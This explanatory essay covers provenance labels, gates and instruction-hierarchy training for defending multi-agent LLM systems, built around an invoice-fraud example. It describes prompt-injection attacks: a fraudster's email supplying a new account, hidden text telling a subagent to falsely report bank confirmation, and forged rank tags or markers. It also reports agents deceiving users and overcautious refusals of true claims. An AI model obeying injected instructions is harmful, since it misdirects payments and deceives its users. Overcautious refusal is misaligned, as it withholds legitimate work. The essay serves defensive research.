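Multiplying this out gives one product for each way of choosing a source for every supplier, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 products of ten tokens each. Twenty suppliers would give over a million. PosBool(X) doesn't shorten the list, because none of the products contains another.

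Instead of multiplying the label out, the software can store it as a circuit, which records each addition and multiplication once, with links to its inputs. Ten additions and nine multiplications make 19 operations, and a batch of 20 would need 39. To evaluate the label, the software goes through the operations once, in order.

Let the emails have the level Outside and the company records the level Tool. The company later finds that someone tampered with record b₇ and sets it to None:

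| Form of label | Size | Level at first | After the company withdraws b₇ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 1 value | Tool | Still reads Tool, which is now wrong |
| Set of sources | 20 tokens | Outside | Shows that b₇ was involved, but not whether the order needed it |
| Polynomial, multiplied out | 1,024 products | Tool | Falls to Outside |
| Circuit | 19 operations on 20 tokens | Tool | Falls to Outside |

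The single level is correct at first, but it doesn't record b₇, so the company can't correct it without going back to the sources.

The set of sources starts at Outside because the software has to treat all 20 sources as necessary. A gate that requires Tool would therefore block a batch that it would allow if it used the single level. In an investigation the set is more useful than the level, since the company can find every order that b₇ might have affected and review them by hand. Some of those reviews would be unnecessary. For example, if the company withdrew email a₇ instead of b₇, the set would still flag the order, while the polynomial and the circuit would show that it was still at Tool.

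A circuit contains the same information as the polynomial, but some of it takes longer to extract. One pass over the circuit gives the level, but a list of all the alternatives would still have 1,024 entries.

In the batch example, the brackets alone keep the label short, because no result is used twice. Circuits help more when agents reuse one another's work. Suppose a message travels through many layers of agents, and each agent may receive it from any agent in the previous layer. *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (Fan, Koutris and Roy, 2025) shows that a circuit for all possible routes grows in proportion to the number of links. An ordinary written expression has to repeat a result each time the result is used. For some of these networks, any such expression eventually grows faster than any fixed power of the number of links.

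### Loops between agents

Agents often work in loops. Suppose a writer (w) drafts a letter to the print shop and a critic (c) comments on it. The draft contains a payment date from the user's request (u), and the critic repeats the date in its comments. For the next draft, the writer can take the date from the request or from the comments. If D is the date's label in the draft and C is its label in the comments, then

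D = w·(u + C)

C = c·D

Substituting the second equation into the first again and again gives

D = wu + w²cu + w³c²u + …

Each additional product represents one more pass through the critic. A real exchange ends, so the software could give each draft its own label, and the record would grow by three operations a round. But if the agents keep overwriting one shared file, the file's label depends on itself and the series never ends. *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) explains that this is why the most general provenance for recursive queries consists of infinite series instead of polynomials.

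The two equations are already a finite record of the series, and Tannen notes that such equations always exist. The difficulty is evaluating them. If every token counts as 1, the number of derivations is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

The absorption law, a + a·b = a, solves this for many purposes. The second product, w²cu, is wu multiplied by wc, so wu absorbs it. It absorbs every later product in the same way, leaving D = wu. The date was already in the user's request, so sending it through the critic gave it no new support.

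Fan, Koutris and Roy prove that absorption always leaves a finite record. They draw each derivation as a tree, with the result at the root and the inputs at the leaves. If the same item appears twice on a path from root to leaf, cutting out the part between the two appearances leaves a smaller tree that still derives the result and adds no inputs. The smaller tree's product therefore absorbs the larger tree's. Only finitely many trees have no such repetition.

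Absorption preserves the answer to any question where a detour can't improve the result. This covers trust, clearance and the four levels of authority, because passing through another agent never raises a level. It also covers the lowest price and the highest confidence, as long as the labels keep their exponents. For example, if w = 0.9, c = 0.8 and u = 1, the first product gives a confidence of 0.9, the second gives 0.648, and later ones give less.

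The number of derivations is lost, and so is the fact that the critic handled the date. An investigator who wanted to know which agents had handled the letter would need the original equations or a log. But if the critic had changed the date, the new date would be a different item. Every derivation of it would depend on the critic, so c would appear in every product and absorption could not remove it.

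Loops also make it easy to get a withdrawal wrong. Suppose the user's request turns out to be forged, so u = None, and both agents have the level Tool. The equations then reduce to

D = min(Tool, D)

D = None and D = Tool both satisfy this, but with D = Tool the writer and the critic support only each other, and no other source supports either of them. The standard method, which Fan, Koutris and Roy describe, sets every derived item to 0 and repeats the calculation until nothing changes, which gives None here. Software that started from the old labels would leave the date at Tool.

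*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) compares other ways to keep the record finite. One keeps only derivations in which no item depends on itself, which also makes the count finite (the date has one such derivation). Another keeps only the shallowest derivations, as the database engine Soufflé does. This helps programmers find errors, but it seems a poor basis for deciding authority. If an account number came directly from an email and also, in more steps, from a check with the bank, the software would keep only the derivation from the email.

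### Fixed queries and single runs

Database theorists mostly measure cost for a fixed query on a growing database. Tannen notes that for a query without recursion, the time needed to compute the polynomials is at most some fixed power of the database's size. The power depends on the query, because a query that joins k tables of n rows each may derive a result in up to nᵏ ways.

Sometimes no circuit can avoid this. Suppose a query looks for the cheapest group of k companies, out of n, that all trade with one another. *Evaluating Datalog over Semirings* (2024) uses a known result that any circuit for this kind of problem needs on the order of nᵏ operations. With 100 companies, a group of three takes about a million operations and a group of six about a trillion.

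Recursive queries have similar guarantees if the semiring obeys absorption. Any fixed recursive query then has a circuit whose size is at most a fixed power of the database's size. *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* (2021) cites a further result that a circuit for n possible derived rows needs only n + 1 layers.

Provenance can take even less computation when the data is shaped much like a tree. *Provenance Circuits for Trees and Treelike Instances* (Amarilli, Bourhis and Senellart, 2015) gives a method that builds the circuit in time proportional to the size of the data. But the method first converts the query into another form, and the time this takes can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the query gets larger.

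These guarantees do not transfer directly to agents. Every prompt is in effect a new query, and a longer chain of agents is a longer query, so a bound that holds the query fixed is of little use for predicting what happens as chains grow. However, a gate can work with less provenance than a database, because an agent's record covers a single run, while a database label covers every way the data could produce a result. If the software records 1,000 operations during the run, the circuit has 1,000 operations.

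Circuits and absorption carry over because they depend only on the algebra. Finding out which operations took place inside the language model takes the most work.

Measurements from real databases are encouraging but limited in the same way. In a talk, Tannen put ORCHESTRA's overhead at about 30% with provenance stored as a graph. Tannen gave no baseline and didn't specify whether the figure was for time or storage, so it is only a rough guide.

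Sen and colleagues tested ProvSQL, which stores one operation for every row and every step of a query, on databases of 1 to 10 GB. They used a 16-core consumer computer with 64 GB of memory. Overall, queries took about two to three times as long with provenance as without, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as the databases grew.

Two queries had higher overheads, though still below a factor of four. For another, tracking provenance happened to lead the database to use a faster plan, and at one database size the overhead disappeared. A query with eight aggregate calculations, such as sums and averages, ran out of memory on databases larger than 2 GB. ProvSQL could run only 6 of the 22 queries in the standard benchmark without changes, and it does not support recursive queries.

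The time and memory needed also depend on what the company wants to compute from the label. Counting derivations and listing sets of sources took about the same time. Computing probabilities was harder, because one source may appear in several parts of a label, and the software can't treat those parts as independent. On the 1 GB database, ProvSQL tracked provenance for all 29 test queries but ran out of memory on three when it had to compute probabilities.

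An agent that queries a database would face similar overhead for the query, but we can't use that to estimate the overhead of tracking what the agent then does with the answer.

### Time and text in agent systems

In agent systems, the amount of computation needed to check provenance depends mostly on whether the check requires extra calls to a language model. *Causality Laundering* (2026) checks a graph of the agent's run with ordinary code. *Agent-Sentry* does the same but asks a model to judge the 3.1% of actions that its other checks don't settle. ProvenanceGuard, the system in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), makes an average of 3.6 model calls per case. *SPIDES* (2026) protects browser agents by hiding untrusted values, which a separate model can read.

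| System | What the figure covers | Cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causality Laundering* | One complete check | Under 1 ms | 100 ms to several seconds for a model call |
| *Agent-Sentry* | Checks over a whole run | 0.073 s | 2.4 s if a model judges every action |
| ProvenanceGuard | One case, on two different models | 2.9 s and 7.5 s | Two simpler methods, faster on the commercial models |
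| *SPIDES* | One browser task, across models | $0.37 to $1.42 | $0.17 to $0.66 with no defense |

The systems ran different tasks on different hardware, so the rows can't be used to rank them. In these results, ordinary code adds almost nothing to run time, while extra model calls can add seconds or double the price. CaMeL's nearly threefold increase in token use fits this pattern. NeuroTaint takes about 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, but it runs after the agent has finished, so users don't wait for it.

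In the *SPIDES* tests, input text made up most of the tokens with every defense. The agent often opened hidden values because it judged that it needed them, and each one adds text to the context.

The labels themselves need not add any text for a model to read. ProvSQL gives every result a 128-bit identifier and stores the circuit in a separate file. Agent software could likewise attach an identifier to each message and let the gate look up the label. If a model had to read the batch order's label instead, it would read 10,240 token names in the multiplied-out version, or 20 in the version with brackets.

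Permissions that travel with a task add data or delay at every handoff. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons, the credentials that become invalid if someone removes a restriction. Each handoff added an average of 119 bytes. An alternative in which every agent signs and re-encodes the whole previous credential grew by about 33% per handoff and approached 2 MB after 25 handoffs. Requesting a new credential from a central server at each handoff roughly doubled the delay.

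The 25-handoff chains ran without a language model, with a fixed network delay of 20 ms per handoff. In a separate test with working agents, a request took 10.8 seconds on average, and model calls took about 10 seconds of that. Some credentials take longer to check. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026), verification time rose from about 7 ms with no delegations to 51 ms with three.

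These credentials record who passed on permission, which is simpler than recording where content came from. No one seems to have published measurements of content labels across a long chain of working agents. *Causality Laundering* used graphs with tens of tool calls and warns against extrapolating to much longer histories. Agent-Sentry's runs averaged two consequential calls each.

A rough estimate suggests that model judgments would be a bigger problem than the size of the provenance circuit. A circuit with a few thousand operations is still tiny by database standards, but one of Agent-Sentry's model judgments takes 1.2 seconds, so a judgment at each of 25 handoffs would add 30 seconds.

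### Useful work that labels block

Blocked work can easily be a bigger loss than storage or computing time. The strictest planner in the FIDES experiments lost more than half of its banking tasks, and narrowing permissions at every handoff lowered the task completion rate of MasDrift's agents by up to 36 percentage points.

Longer tasks may make this worse. In the simulation by Gregory and colleagues, layouts that sent results through intermediate agents fell further behind the ideal layout as tasks grew from 4 to 20 tool calls. A random network of five agents with 7 of the 10 possible links performed nearly as well as one with all 10, and it has fewer links to monitor.

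The simulation counted tool calls that introduce a restrictive label or run under one. A real policy would allow some of those calls, so the figures measure how much work could be blocked. Gregory and colleagues leave tests on real workloads to future research.

A more detailed label reduces blocked work only if the software can recognize alternative sources. If it must multiply the provenance tokens of everything the model read, the resulting polynomial holds no more information than the set of sources. The extra detail helps when the software can observe the steps that produced a result, as in a database query, a fixed program like CaMeL's, or an exact match between an account number and a company record.

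The choice of provenance also depends on how long the company keeps an item. A transfer may be final within minutes, and by the time a source turns out to be bad, the company can no longer stop it by recalculating its level from a polynomial. A set of sources would still let the company find the other transfers it needs to review. An account number in an agent's long-term memory may go on authorizing payments for months, so being able to recalculate its level is more useful. The company could also send only the level with each message and keep the circuit in a separate log. The gate's check would then take as little computation as possible, but whenever a level was corrected, the company would have to update every copy already sent.

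## Whether models can be trained to respect provenance labels

If software sends a trust level with each message, both the gate and the language model can use it. The model could take the level into account while it decides what to do, before it proposes a tool call. This helps only if the model respects the level, and so far that has required training.

A model that respects provenance labels should take orders only from sources with the right to give them, but it can still learn from other sources. Suppose the user asks for a draft payment, and the print shop's email contains an order to pay at once. The model should follow the user and only draft the payment. It should still learn from the email that the company owes €4,000. If the email's author also writes that the finance director has approved the new account, the model should treat this as the author's claim, with no more authority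 than the rest of the email.

A fair test counts the harmless requests that a model refuses as well as the attacks that succeed. If it counted only successful attacks, a model that ignored every email would pass, even though it couldn't pay invoices sent by email.

### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of instruction sources that a model is trained to follow when instructions conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced the idea, ranking the developer's system message above the user's messages and both above tool outputs.

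"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 on two kinds of synthetic example. For instructions that agree, it split a request into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. For instance, a request for a short reminder in French could become a system message asking for French and a user message asking for a short reminder. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For instructions that conflict, the model learned to answer as though it had never received the lower-ranked one.

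A chatbot with one developer and one user may need little more than this, but a chain of agents does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that these rankings rely on a handful of message roles that developers fix during training, and that every instruction with the same role has the same rank. In the invoice case, the roles group together items that should have different authority:

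| Item | Usual role | What it should be able to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The company's standing rules | System | The limits on every payment |
| The user's request | User | Whether to pay |
| The coordinating agent's order | User, when it reaches the payment subagent | Only what its sources could decide |
| The supplier records | Tool | The account |
| The email | Tool | The amount |

More levels would separate the supplier records from the email, but a ranking settles only conflicts between instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) includes in its definition that a model should follow both instructions if they are compatible. The user's request to pay the print shop is compatible with an email that gives the print shop's new account number, so a model that followed the hierarchy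 perfectly could still send the money to the fraudster. To prevent this, the company would need a higher-ranked rule that the email contradicts, such as "pay suppliers only at the account on file".

### A benchmark with up to twelve levels

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, from April 2026, tests whether models can follow a ranking that they first see in the prompt. Each ranked instruction has a number written around it as a text tag, and a rule at the top of the prompt tells the model that the lowest number wins a conflict. There are 853 tasks:

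- In 427 coding tasks, the model solves a short programming problem while following 12 style instructions, some of which conflict. For example, one may require tabs for indentation and another two spaces. The tasks have up to 12 levels, and on average six of the instructions still apply after the model has resolved the conflicts.
- The other 426 tasks come from the prompts of 46 real-world agents, with conflicting instructions added. They have up to seven levels, and an average of 12.8 instructions apply.

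The researchers assigned the numbers at random, so the wording of an instruction gives no clue to its rank.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models tested, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. By contrast, OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because a model passes a task only if it gets every instruction right. A model that followed each of six instructions 87% of the time, independently, would pass only about 43% of tasks (0.87⁶). Models with these scores may therefore still resolve most individual conflicts correctly. But a single wrong argument makes a payment wrong, so the strict score is probably more useful for agents.

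The researchers compared coding tasks with six levels of authority and no conflicts, eight levels and four conflicts, and twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts, while keeping the number of applicable instructions the same. Accuracy was 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points lower on the hardest version than on the easiest, depending on the model. Because the levels, conflicts and total instructions all increased together, the test doesn't show which of them caused the drop. A company that used the four levels of authority would have far fewer than the twelve in the hardest version.

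Reasoning before answering made a large difference. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% with no reasoning and 60.9% with a lot of it. Several stronger models have come out since April and may well do better.

The way the researchers wrote the ranking also affected the models' performance, although it shouldn't have. When they replaced the tags with scores in which the highest number wins, without changing the order of the instructions, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0. They then changed each score by up to three, again keeping the same order, and between 8% and 17% of the tasks switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass for five of the six models tested. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

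For agents, provenance-tracking software would evaluate each item's polynomial and write the resulting level into the prompt as a tag. The benchmark assumes that someone trustworthy has done this, and it contains no instructions meant to deceive the model. An attacker could send an email containing a fake tag with the highest rank. Zhang and colleagues mention this danger but leave testing it to later work.

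### Preference training with five levels

In June 2026, Bolliger and Jäger trained a model on a longer ranking with five levels: the platform's policies (level 0), the developer's instructions (1), settings for the individual user (2), the user's message (3), and data and tool outputs (4). This gives ten pairs of levels that can conflict.

They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and added special tokens to mark the start and end of each level. First they trained it on about 10,000 example answers, mostly to teach it the new format. Then they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt x. The better answer, y_w, follows the higher level, and the worse one, y_l, follows the lower. Training compares the current model π with a frozen earlier copy, π_ref:

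Δr = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

Δr grows as the model comes to favor the better answer more than the copy did. For a conflict in which level i should win against level j, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ(β·Δr − δ(i, j))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The margin δ is the new part. A larger margin means that the model has to favor the better answer more strongly to reach the same loss. Standard training has no margin. Bolliger and Jäger tried a linear margin, α(j − i), which depends on how far apart the levels are, and a bilateral margin, α(j − i)(4 − i), which also depends on how high the threatened level is. With their value of α = 0.3, the margins include:

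| Conflict | Linear margin | Bilateral margin |
|---|---|---|
| Platform policy against tool output | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Platform policy against developer | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| User against tool output | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An email that contradicts the user is a conflict of the last kind, so the bilateral method gives the invoice case the smallest margin of the ten pairs.

The researchers then tested the models on new conflicts, on the same conflicts as plain text without the level markers, and on matching harmless prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers:

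| Version of the model | Conflicts resolved correctly | Same conflicts without markers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| After example answers only | 33.2% | 49.3% | 9.2% |
| Standard preference training | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| Linear margin | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Bilateral margin | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |
| Linear margin, three levels | 77.8% | 78.0% | 7.4% |

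The bilateral margin resolved the most conflicts and refused about half as many harmless prompts as standard training. It worked best when the conflicting levels were far apart. It correctly resolved 97.5% of conflicts between platform policy and tool output, but an average of 71.9% of those between neighboring levels.

The improvement from 24.5% to 83.8% overstates what the model learned about authority. The original model had never seen the new markers and gave no answer to about half of the marked prompts. On plain text, where the original model could respond normally, the improvement was from 66.0% to 79.3%.

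All these figures come from one small model, trained once in each configuration. Bolliger and Jäger excluded agents that call tools or talk to other agents, and did not test attacks designed to defeat their training.

### Recognizing content instead of the label

With the bilateral margin, the model resolved 83.8% of conflicts with level markers and 79.3% without them, so the markers added only 4.5 points. The wording or position of the text seems to have been enough for the model to choose the right side in most conflicts.

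Bolliger and Jäger treat success on plain text as a sign that the training generalizes. That is reasonable if the goal is to settle ordinary conflicts, but it is less reassuring for provenance. If a model recognizes platform policy by how it reads, an attacker can write an email that reads the same way. The model that Ye and colleagues examined had this weakness.

The three-level version supports this reading. The researchers trained it with the platform, the developer and the user's settings merged into one level. The model still correctly resolved most conflicts between platform policies and the other two sources, presumably because platform policies are easy to recognize. Developer instructions and user settings look much more alike, and the model correctly resolved only 51.1% of the conflicts between them.

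Account numbers contain even fewer clues about authority. The one in the email and the one in the supplier records are both strings of digits, so a model that relies on content can't tell which has more authority. Zhang and colleagues removed such clues by assigning ranks at random, and models scored much lower in their study than in the other, though the two are hard to compare because they used different models, tasks and scoring rules. Ranks could also be assigned at random in training data. If the same sentence appeared with a high rank in one example and a low rank in another, the model could reduce its loss only by using the label.

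### Labels in the model's input

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A provenance label written as a tag adds a few tokens, and the model has to infer from context which words the label covers. Developers can instead build the label into the embeddings of the words it covers.

Bolliger and Jäger used a method of this kind called segment embeddings, along with their markers. For a token x at level h, the model receives

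E(x, h) = E_token(x) + E_level(h)

where training sets the values of E_level for each level. A digit in the email and the same digit in the user's message therefore have different embeddings.

ASIDE (Zverev et al., 2025) rotates the embeddings of data but not those of instructions. It groups the numbers in each data embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This preserves the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, so words in the data keep their relations to one another, but the model can distinguish them from the same words in an instruction. ASIDE adds no trainable parameters.

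| Kind of label | Can an email imitate it? | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Written tag | Yes, unless software removes imitations | Any, chosen at run time |
| Special marker tokens | Only if software turns the email's text into a marker | Fixed in training |
| Segment embedding | No, if software assigns the level correctly | Fixed in training |
| ASIDE's rotation | No, if software assigns the type correctly | Two |

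The main advantage over written tags is that an email's author controls its words but not what the software adds to their embeddings. The protection still depends on the software. Bolliger and Jäger's program reads each token's level from the markers, so an attacker who got a false marker into the prompt would also change the embeddings of the tokens after it.

Written tags let a company add a level for a new supplier's agent without retraining the model. But no method in the table can carry a whole provenance polynomial in a useful form, so software would still have to evaluate it first and give the model only the result.

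Segment embeddings affected refusals more than conflict resolution. When Bolliger and Jäger removed them from the version with a linear margin, correct resolutions fell only from 71.9% to 67.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They think the model could detect that a passage had markers but couldn't match the passage to a level, so it refused most prompts with this structure. The embeddings therefore seem to help the model use low-ranked content as information, which an email subagent has to do constantly.

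An embedding labels only what the model reads, so software still has to supply a label for the summary that the email subagent writes.

### Identity cues and invalid proofs

Labels can also mislead a model that relies on them too much. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested how models react to information about who made a claim. In one experiment, three models saw claims such as "the expense is approved" and could either request the action, such as a reimbursement, or take a safe step, such as asking for verification. Each of the 60 tasks had two versions with identical text, one in which the claim was true and one in which it was false, so no cue could reveal the truth. The experiment therefore measured only how much the models relied on such cues.

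The effect varied by model. A cue that identified the source but gave it no authority to approve anything made no difference to Claude Sonnet 5 or Llama 4 Maverick. With or without it, Sonnet never requested the action on a false claim, and Maverick did so 98.3% of the time. The cue lowered Nemotron 3 Super's requests on false claims from 50.0% to 0%, but its requests on true claims also fell, by 56.7 points, so it had not become better at telling true claims from false ones. Irrelevant details in the same format raised Nemotron's request rate to 83.3% for both true and false claims.

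A separate experiment with 24 tasks used a stronger cue that combined a verified identity with delegated authority. The cue raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron requested the action on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points, and it raised the rate on true claims by similar amounts.

Zhu and colleagues then gave models invalid proofs of authorization and compared what they requested with what the gate allowed:

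| Model | Requested the action | Gate allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column follows from the design, since the gate rejects every invalid proof. The other column shows how much the results depend on the choice of model without a gate.

Training can't solve the problem completely, because a model can detect only some of the defects in a proof. In a test of ten changes to the proofs, only the reuse of an outdated proof clearly reduced requests in at least three models. A model can read a date or a signer's name, but it can't check a cryptographic signature by reading a description of it. The researchers followed up on 257 refusals by giving the models the correct facts, and the models chose a safe step in all 257 cases.

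The gate also fails when enough signers are compromised to satisfy its policy (the authority cut). In tests of this case, Llama 4 Maverick requested the action on every false claim, and the gate let every request through. When too few signers were compromised, the model requested nothing, so the gate had nothing to block. Llama was the only model that qualified for this test, partly because of how it had behaved in a pilot, so the result illustrates how the gate works but is weak evidence about models in general. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding an independent check of the facts, which for the invoice would mean confirming the account with the print shop or its bank.

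A much smaller pilot compared labels and a gate on the same questions. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 yes-or-no questions about invented records, such as whether someone had agreed to a registration. They asked each question twice, with the options in a different order, and added copies of a false summary that contradicted the record:

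| Correct answers out of 64 | No false summary | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records without labels | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| Records with source labels | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Summaries removed by a gate | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The labels helped until a false summary was added, and with five copies of that summary the model did no better than guessing. The gate removed the summaries, so the model received the same prompt each time and its scores could not change. The gate would also have removed any true summaries. These results are weak evidence about larger models. Even with labels and no false summary, swapping the answer options changed the model's answer to 19 of the 32 questions.

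### Messages from other agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a well-defined request and result. They have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The invoice agents mostly work like tools in this sense, but a print shop's agent that negotiated payment terms would not.

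Making agents more suspicious in general is a poor substitute for labels. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the same research, reports that Anthropic divided important information among several agents and had them find the best option. The groups succeeded at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. More skepticism suppressed correct objections, while more openness raised the risk of manipulation. A label could avoid some of this tradeoff, because it lets an agent doubt the email's account number without doubting the supplier records.

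Rankings don't help when two people have equal authority. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark settles a tie by following the last instruction, which in a group food order would favor whoever wrote last. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users their own agents and had the agents share things like a budget or a food order. In all four environments, the results were worse than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

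The remedies in *Worse Together* depended on the task. When agents shared a budget, it helped to name a team leader and set clear priorities, which created a hierarchy where there was none. For group orders, the researchers blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, so the remedy did not depend on agents judging when to read. This fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did.

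Anthropic's largest published team of agents combined a simple hierarchy with outside controls. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of the model reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The prompt made one agent the lead and told the other 999 to expect work from it and to ask it about unclear tasks. The agents exchanged tasks and notes through a shared database.

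The agents ran in separate sandboxes without internet access. A classifier checked each command or file edit before it took effect, and a monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards. These controls applied whether or not a helper had good reason to trust the message it was acting on. The task itself gave further protection, because a grader checked each proof and would reject a false one even if a helper reported success. Some other tasks lack this protection, since a bank transfer to the wrong account, for example, can look valid.

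### What training adds to a gate

Training can influence decisions that never reach a gate, such as what a subagent reports. Suppose hidden text in the fraudster's email tells the email subagent to report that the bank has already confirmed the new account. The subagent includes this in its summary, the coordinating agent passes it on, and the user approves the payment because of it. The approval is genuine, so the gate lets the transfer through. A model that respected the email's label would have reported only that the email's author claimed the bank had confirmed the account.

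Many judgments of this kind are hard to write as rules. A user who asks an agent to "sort out the print shop" may want it to pay, complain or ask for a corrected invoice, and the email may help show which. A gate can check a transfer against a policy, but it can't determine how much an email should influence how the agent understands the request.

A model that respects labels would also waste less work, because it could look up the account in the supplier records before proposing a payment, instead of proposing the account given in the email and waiting for a refusal. But training can make a model too cautious. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, under a policy that required two of three signatures, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true.

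The argument for keeping the gate is that trained models still make mistakes, and an attacker can try again. Bolliger and Jäger's best result for any pair of levels was 97.5%. If a model resisted each of 40 emails independently with that probability, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, and this makes repetition more dangerous than the calculation suggests. A company would also have to retest whenever it changed models, while the gate's rule about accounts could stay the same.

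I think the gate should determine whether a bank transfer goes through, and training should reduce how often the gate has to block one. The company might rely on training alone for actions it can easily undo, such as drafting a reply. It may have no better option than training for the wording of a summary.

The two protections help most when they fail for different reasons. If the gate uses a second language model to judge whether a payment looks authorized, the same misleading text may fool both models. In tests by He and colleagues, a false label misled the reviewing model in much this way. The gate should therefore read the label from the software's own record, never from the model's description of where the account number came from. Even then, a false label in that record would mislead both the gate and a well-trained model.
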